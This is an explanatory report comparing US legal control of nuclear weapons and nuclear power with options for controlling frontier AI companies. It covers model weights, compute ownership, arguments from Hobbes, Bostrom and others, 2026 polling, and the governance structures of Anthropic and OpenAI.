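# Government Control of Private Frontier AI Companies, Compared with the Control of Nuclear Weapons

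## What is being controlled: AI companies, nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI companies are the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A few private companies, most of them American, own the best of these models, and governments are deciding how far the law should control them. People on several sides of that debate cite nuclear technology as a precedent, because the US government took charge of it almost from the start. US law treats nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations very differently, so the usefulness of the precedent depends on which of the two is compared with AI.

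"Private" here means only that the state does not own the company. Members of the public can buy shares in several of these companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), this beat the $75 billion record for an initial public offering, which SpaceX had set in June.

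### What a frontier AI company owns

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These six companies are a fair starting list of the American AI industry. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, develops its own models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI in 2026 and also rents out computing capacity. Nvidia's main business is designing the chips that the others need. Microsoft and Amazon are also important, chiefly as owners of data centres. Outside the United States, the main developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

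A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and copying the weights leaves the original intact. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models instead. Customers send questions over the internet, and the company's servers send back answers.

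Selling access to a model lets customers copy part of its ability without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this came from distillation.

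Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A law can set a compute threshold, a number of operations, and attach a duty to every model whose training took more. Chips supply this computing power, and the data centres that house them need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

A frontier company need not own any of this, and Anthropic mostly rents. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to the document it filed before selling shares (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its main compute commitments are seven contracts worth $630 billion in all, with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that by value and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX deal could reach $120.5 billion through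 2029, Fried notes, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has also begun to buy its own chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of what a data centre costs. Even so, a government trying to control Anthropic's compute would find most of it on other companies' property.

AI companies also depend on what their researchers know. Training a frontier model is partly a craft, and only a fairly small workforce knows how to do it. By Fried's figures, Anthropic took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee, slightly less than Nvidia's $7.2 million. A state can take over a data centre or a file, but researchers can resign and take their knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were former OpenAI employees, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* recounts.

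### What a bomb and a reactor have in common

Nuclear technology uses fissile material, a physical ingredient that AI lacks. This is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or reactor. When a slow-moving neutron strikes an atom of it, the atom splits, gives off energy and releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. *Fissile material*, a glossary entry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, lists uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the three main fissile materials. The last two matter most in practice. The numbers mark isotopes, versions of an element that differ in how many neutrons each atom holds.

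Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, which is slow and expensive because the isotopes are so similar. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes three levels of enrichment. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%. Above 20%, the material is highly enriched, and a state or group with enough of it and enough skill could make a weapon. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more. Operators can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel so that it makes bomb material, and they can also dilute bomb material into fuel.

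Plutonium ties the two uses together even more closely, because reactors produce it. Some of the uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls it misleading to say that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is useless for weapons, because even a bomb that misfired could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT.

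The knowledge also overlaps because the first reactors were steps towards the bomb. The NRC dates the first stable chain reaction to 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite blocks in Chicago. The pile belonged to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic weapon. A reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in September 1944 to produce plutonium. No reactor generated electricity until December 1951, when one produced enough to light four bulbs.

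The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is obtaining fissile material, so much of nuclear control consists of counting and guarding it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted the material to weapons.

### Two sets of rules

Although nuclear weapons and nuclear power share materials and knowledge, the United States has a separate body of law for each. Both appear in Title 42 (*The Public Health and Welfare*) of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, and both begin with a prohibition.

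One section makes it a crime for any person, anywhere, knowingly to help develop an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use one. The only exception is for the government's own weapons programme. A company may work on bombs as a government contractor, but it cannot own one. The U.S. Code sets the penalty at 25 years to life in prison.

The other section covers what the statute calls "utilization or production facilities", meaning reactors and the plants that produce fissile material. It too forbids anyone to build, own or run such a facility, but it makes an exception for licence holders. U.S. Code provisions on commercial licences authorise the regulator to license applicants. According to the text of the statute on OpenJurist, a free online law library, the regulator may not license a company that it has reason to believe is under foreign ownership or control, or issue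 a licence that in its opinion would harm national defence or public health and safety. A private company that meets these conditions can own a nuclear power station and sell the electricity for profit.

The separate regimes for nuclear weapons and nuclear power developed gradually. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put both bombs and reactors under what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls "a virtual Government monopoly", and Congress opened reactors to private ownership only in 1954. Under a programme announced in January 1955, power companies paid for their reactors, but the government still owned the nuclear fuel and lent it to them. Private companies could not own it until Congress changed the law in 1964.

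At first, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also built the weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the safety of power stations. By 1974, according to the NRC's *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies, and Congress abolished the AEC. The NRC, which regulates only civilian nuclear activity, took over regulation in January 1975. The weapons work moved elsewhere in government and is now done by the Department of Energy.

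A proposal to "regulate AI like nuclear" can mean treating it like nuclear weapons or like nuclear power. Under rules like those for weapons, no company could possess the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand theirs over, and the state would train new models itself or hire contractors to do it. This would end the private industry. Under rules like those for nuclear power, the industry would stay private, and companies would keep their weights, staff and profits. They would need official approval before doing certain things, perhaps before a large training run or a release, and would have to let inspectors in. People who invoke the nuclear precedent do not always say which they want, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the other.

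### The ways law reaches a company

Ownership and licensing are only two of the means a government has. The full set, for present purposes, has eight members.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and in the United States a federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.
- An agency rule fills in the detail of a statute and binds companies in the same way, as when the NRC in 1991 required reactor owners to monitor their plants' performance against set goals.
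- A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions.
- An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which can press companies only with powers the agencies already have and which the next president can cancel.
- A contract binds a company to terms it has accepted in exchange for the government's money or business.
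- A lawsuit asks a court to order compensation, or to order a company to stop something, and it usually comes after the harm.
- Ownership gives the state the company's decisions directly, and nationalisation is the transfer of a company, its assets or its essential decisions to the state.
- A treaty binds the states that join it, and each of them must then use some other instrument on this list to bind the companies on its territory.

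The list does not include voluntary pledges such as the September 2026 accord. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but a company that misses its deadlines faces no penalty.

### Chronology

Nuclear technology:

- August 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
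- August 1946: The first Atomic Energy Act creates the AEC and reserves nuclear technology to the government.
- August 1954: President Eisenhower signs a second Atomic Energy Act, which lets private companies own reactors under licence.
- 1957: The IAEA begins work. In September the Price-Anderson Act sets up financial protection for the public and the industry in case of a major reactor accident.
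- March 1970: The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, comes into force.
- January 1975: The NRC opens.

Frontier AI:

- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act comes into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day in office.
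- September 2025: California enacts a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- 2026: The Trump administration wants Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refuses, and the Pentagon deems the company a supply-chain risk, as Tom's Hardware reports.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the six companies sign the accord, on the date that Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, gives.
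- October 2026: The White House announces the Super Intelligence Force, its task force on AI policy.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the companies agree the first deadlines under the accord. By Stan's account, each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December.

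## The argument that dangerous technology requires government

Most proposals to put AI companies under legal control rest on a general argument about dangerous technology, and the argument is a good deal older than AI. It runs in five steps:

1. Some technologies allow a few people to harm a very large number of others.
2. The owners of such a technology keep most of the gain from it, while most of the harm, if it comes, falls on people who had no say.
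3. Competition punishes restraint. An owner who slows down for safety's sake loses money or position to a rival who does not.
4. Promises among rivals give little protection, because each rival does best by breaking the promise while the others keep it.
5. Only an authority that can compel everyone at once can remove this pressure, so dangerous technology requires government.

Physical facts determine how easily a technology lets people do great harm, and nobody knows how easily until the technology is invented. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other scientists would have found it too,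 and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Real nuclear bombs need fissile material, which is hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck.

Bostrom suggests that a small private gain could lead people to impose an enormous harm on outsiders, which economists call an externality. He imagines an action that slightly raises a person's income but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He thinks a gain of less than 1% might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, a gain of more than 2% would still tempt them.

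Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic account of why rivals cannot simply agree to hold back. In chapter 13 he argues that people are equal enough that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of allies. Without a common power over them, each has reason to strike first, since none can be sure that the others will not. Hobbes calls this condition war, even when nobody is fighting. In chapter 14 he adds that it is rational for people to give up their freedom to do as they like if others do the same, but that anyone who did so alone would become prey. A promise is not enough, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and people keep promises only when they fear the consequences of breaking them. The September 2026 accord carries no penalty, so Hobbes would have expected the companies to keep it only while doing so required little sacrifice.

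Some AI executives now say much the same. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies called for a slowdown in 2026 so that regulation could catch up. A company that wants to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone would make this request, but so would a market leader that hoped to burden smaller rivals. The request is therefore only modest evidence for the argument.

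### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two different conclusions from these steps. The weak one is that a society with dangerous technology needs some enforceable law about it. The strong one is that life in a technological age is impossible without government. A person who accepts the weak conclusion can still favour private ownership and light rules. Most of the writers usually cited on this subject support the weak conclusion more clearly than the strong one.

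Hobbes comes closest to the strong conclusion, although he applies it to every age. He says that without a common power there is no farming, navigation, building or science, because people will not make things that their neighbours can seize. He allows one exception, for kings, who have no common power over them. They face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies across every border, but Hobbes finds this tolerable because their forts and guns protect their subjects' industry.

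The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people within an area cannot be safe without some form of government when they are able to do one another great harm. He calls the degree to which they can harm one another "violence interdependence", and says nuclear weapons have made it intense across the whole world because forts cannot protect anyone from missiles. But Deudney thinks an unchecked ruler is as dangerous as having no ruler, so he wants a republican government, in which several powers restrain each other.

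Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

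Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, general protection would require both extremely effective policing and effective global governance. In his example of what the policing might involve, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. This system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not decide whether the protection would justify the loss of liberty. He also notes that better coordination would not remove every danger, because even a perfectly governed world would go ahead with a physics experiment that would destroy the planet if everyone believed the experiment was safe.

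Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, based his case for government on ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argues that older moral rules dealt with neighbours and the near future, whereas modern technology affects people not yet born. They cannot vote, sue or bargain, so somebody in power has to act for them. He asks people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life, and to give a bad forecast more weight than a good one when the two conflict. Jonas grants that an autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and critics have faulted him for this. The weaker conclusion, that dangerous technology requires some form of government, does not depend on that claim, since democracies regularly pass safety laws.

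In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician von Neumann (1955) described a danger that seems to support the strong conclusion, but he proposed a gradual remedy. He had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and Eisenhower had appointed him to the AEC. He argued that from the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the tensions that new technology created could spread into new territory and larger political units. By 1955 there was no room left, and the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its own inventions. Even a minor advance in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a defence. In a passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he recommended a sequence of "small, correct decisions", taken day by day or year by year, and he thought nobody could write a complete recipe in advance.

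Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes technologies that require a certain kind of authority from those that merely fit well with it. It also distinguishes internal authority, among the people who run a technology, from external authority, in the society around them. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that its keepers must work under a centralised and rigid chain of command, whatever sort of state they serve. That requirement is internal, and Winner adds that democracies must try to stop it from spreading into the rest of their politics. The bomb would support the strong conclusion only if the society around it also needed strict central rule, which he does not claim.

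Winner does warn that strict controls within an industry can spread to the society around it. In the 1970s the nuclear industry proposed to run reactors on recycled plutonium, which thieves could use in a bomb. Winner cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who predicted that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover the material would be overwhelming. Wiretaps, informers and even martial law might follow. If a stolen copy of model weights ever looked as dangerous as stolen plutonium, governments would come under similar pressure, and the copy would be much harder to find.

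### The number of holders

The number of people or organisations that hold a dangerous technology makes a great difference to the total risk. Suppose that each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, by accident or on purpose. Each then has a 0.999 chance of getting through the year safely. If there are N holders, all of them get through with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

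1 − 0.999^N

| Holders | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A government can lower these figures by reducing the number of holders, as US law does for nuclear weapons, or by making each holder safer, as reactor licensing aims to do. For 1,000 holders together to be as safe as five, each would have to be about 200 times safer than each of the five.

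Bostrom reasons in a similar way about individuals. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take thousands of such people or just one.

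The 0.1% figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true value for AI. The formula also applies only if the holders are equally risky and independent of one another, and AI developers may be neither. If 1,000 companies ran copies of one model with the same hidden fault, they would tend to fail together. The yearly chance of a failure would then be closer to 0.1% than to 63%, but it would hit all of them at once. More competitors may also lead each company to take more risks, which would raise the yearly chance of a failure. A single theft of model weights could also increase the number of holders from five to thousands overnight.

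The formula also leaves out power. Fewer holders means more power for each, and a holder without rivals may be tempted to abuse it, whether it is a company or a state. If concentration raised each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to about 18%, five holders would be as dangerous as the original 1,000. That is a large increase, but many governments have done terrible things once nobody could stop them.

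### Objections and replies

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes cases in which rivals did restrain themselves. For centuries, Swiss villagers shared mountain pastures and Spanish farmers shared irrigation water under rules that they largely made and enforced themselves. The groups that lasted had clear membership, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Frontier AI has some features that suit this kind of self-regulation, since the companies are few and watch each other closely.

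Ostrom's cases show that self-government can work for modest, repeated harms, but they give much less reason to trust it with rare and enormous ones. A villager who grazes too many cows does small, visible damage, and the village can fine him. A small first penalty makes little sense when the first offence might be a catastrophe. The people who would suffer most from an AI disaster also have no say in any club of AI companies, whereas the Swiss villagers who broke the rules were ruining their own pasture.

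In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that practical knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and no central office can collect it in time to use it. This would be a serious problem for an AI regulator, because most of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that built it, and a rule written for one year's models may not suit the next year's. But Hayek accepted general rules that apply to every firm. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) gives as examples bans on certain poisonous substances and requirements for special precautions in their use. His point about knowledge is therefore a strong argument against the state running AI laboratories itself, but a weaker one against it setting the same safety standard for all of them. Market prices cannot supply the missing knowledge either,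 because a company does not pay for the risk it puts on strangers.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that politics could control technology at all. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in every field of life. He argued that technique develops by its own logic, and that states embrace it as eagerly as companies do because officials depend on experts and want the power that new methods bring.

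Nuclear history gives Ellul's argument considerable support, since governments created the nuclear danger themselves. After Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, the American government set out to build one as fast as possible. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists joined for fear that Nazi Germany would get there first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986. Government scientists also made serious mistakes. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned the people of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

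A defender of government can reply that the superpowers were rivals with no authority above them, so the arms race came from the same competition that makes companies take risks. Governments have also had some success in limiting the danger. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This record contradicts Ellul's claim that politics is powerless, but it does not show that the state is a safe owner, because governments have been much better at keeping the bomb from others than at giving it up themselves.

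Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, fears powerful government more than the dangers it is meant to prevent. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he argued that fear of a catastrophe such as nuclear war or an AI disaster could lead people to accept a totalitarian world state that promises them peace and safety. He linked this to the Antichrist of Christian prophecy, but one can assess the political claim without the theology. Bostrom concedes much of that claim. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because no other country would be left to show a better way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and also points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

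Thiel's fear counts most against the strong conclusion. A national law that makes a few companies test their products is far from a world state, and he would need to show how one leads to the other. Bostrom supplies a possible link when he points out that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so a surveillance system would have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary. A government that accepted this reasoning would build the surveillance system of a police state in response to a hypothetical danger. Laws that respond to known risks, such as the theft of model weights, do not require such a system.

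The objection with the most political weight in Washington concerns China. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and the wider claim is that any regulation weakens national security. The reasoning is respectable, and Hobbes likewise said that nobody should disarm alone, but it applies only to rules that slow American companies more than their foreign rivals. A duty to guard model weights against theft slows the rivals more, because a foreign government that steals the weights gets the results of the training without paying for it. Congress required private reactors to be licensed even during the Cold War.

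Some rules, such as a long compulsory test before every release, would cause real delays. How much a delay matters depends on how close the rival is and whether it accepts a similar rule. The Manhattan Project is a reason to keep checking how close the rival is, since its scientists kept working on the bomb after Germany, the rival they had feared, was defeated.

### Opinion in 2026

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, was about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October that year, he told a group of AI scientists that many of the right ethical principles are already familiar, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026), he also said that decisions about life, freedom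 and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His call for institutions is a version of the weak conclusion, which a person can accept without wanting state ownership or a world government.

American opinion also favours rules. Two national polls from late September give the fullest numbers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises one by the AP-NORC Center, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the other.

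| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | Is AI in the US developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should companies developing AI have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
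| Quinnipiac University Poll | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems? | 74% very, 17% somewhat, 3% not so important, 4% not at all |

The table paraphrases the questions, except for the words in quotation marks. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. The Quinnipiac poll had 1,202 respondents, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

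Polling from February suggests that most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63%, though the result is not exactly comparable with AP-NORC's because Pew recorded 16% as not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". Concern about AI ending humanity has grown only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

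A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival and still think it very unlikely, so the 73% figure does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a disaster. The question about safety standards is better evidence of what people want from government, because it mentions a drawback and 86% still said yes. Few want the technology to end. When Quinnipiac offered four statements about what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

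In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Americans also have little faith in the people who would have to fix the problem. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

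## Who owns frontier AI, and why concentration matters

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, who are few in number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models, Meta and SpaceX run large laboratories, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. To gauge how much power each company has, analysts also count its chips, money and customers.

### Chips, money and customers

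The fullest estimates of computing power come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and answering customers. It measures compute in "H100 equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. A developer with a million H100 equivalents has chips of any make that together match a million H100s.

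| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. Epoch is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips among their laboratories, cloud customers and other products. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt.

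Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

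Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). OpenAI has around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

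### Why the field stays small

Much of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale. Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model and $20 a year serving each customer. Its first-year cost per customer is $220 with 10 million customers and $22 with a billion. A small rival with an equally good model would have to charge ten times as much to break even. The advantage has limits, because the cost of serving customers grows with their number. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

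A newcomer also needs chips, and must promise to pay for them years ahead. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, well above the $630 billion in the seven main contracts that Tully described. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases alone. Few companies could find suppliers willing to sign contracts this large.

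Some of those suppliers also finance their customers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had grown to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, after the banks used their option to buy more. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google put in about $10 billion and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. Broadcom also offers Anthropic loans to help pay for the equipment, and Google may provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met. Google therefore competes with Anthropic, rents computing capacity to it, owns part of it and helps to finance it. SpaceX competes with Google and Anthropic and rents capacity to both.

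Cloud companies also resell the models. When they sell Claude to their own customers, Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own but pays for the compute and gives them a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from equivalent sales and did not pay for the compute. In such arrangements, the developer may be unable to move the chips used for these sales to its own research.

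### Who controls Anthropic

Investors in Anthropic get little control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares, describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A holding company owned by the seven founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters no matter how many shares Anthropic issues. When The Next Web described the plan in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

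The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

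The trustees can dismiss a majority of the directors, but they cannot stop a product themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The prospectus also does not make clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, whom KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

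It is also unclear how long the trust could defy Anthropic's investors and insiders. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust, the main outside check on Anthropic, if the employees side with them.

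The founders' extra votes end once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave state officials a power over it that they lack over Anthropic. State attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity's assets must serve its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for agreeing not to oppose the change.

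Under those conditions, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the business, although it owns only 26% of it. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. No other American frontier company has accepted a veto this strong, and it came from charity law rather than AI law.

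The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much money at stake "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release.

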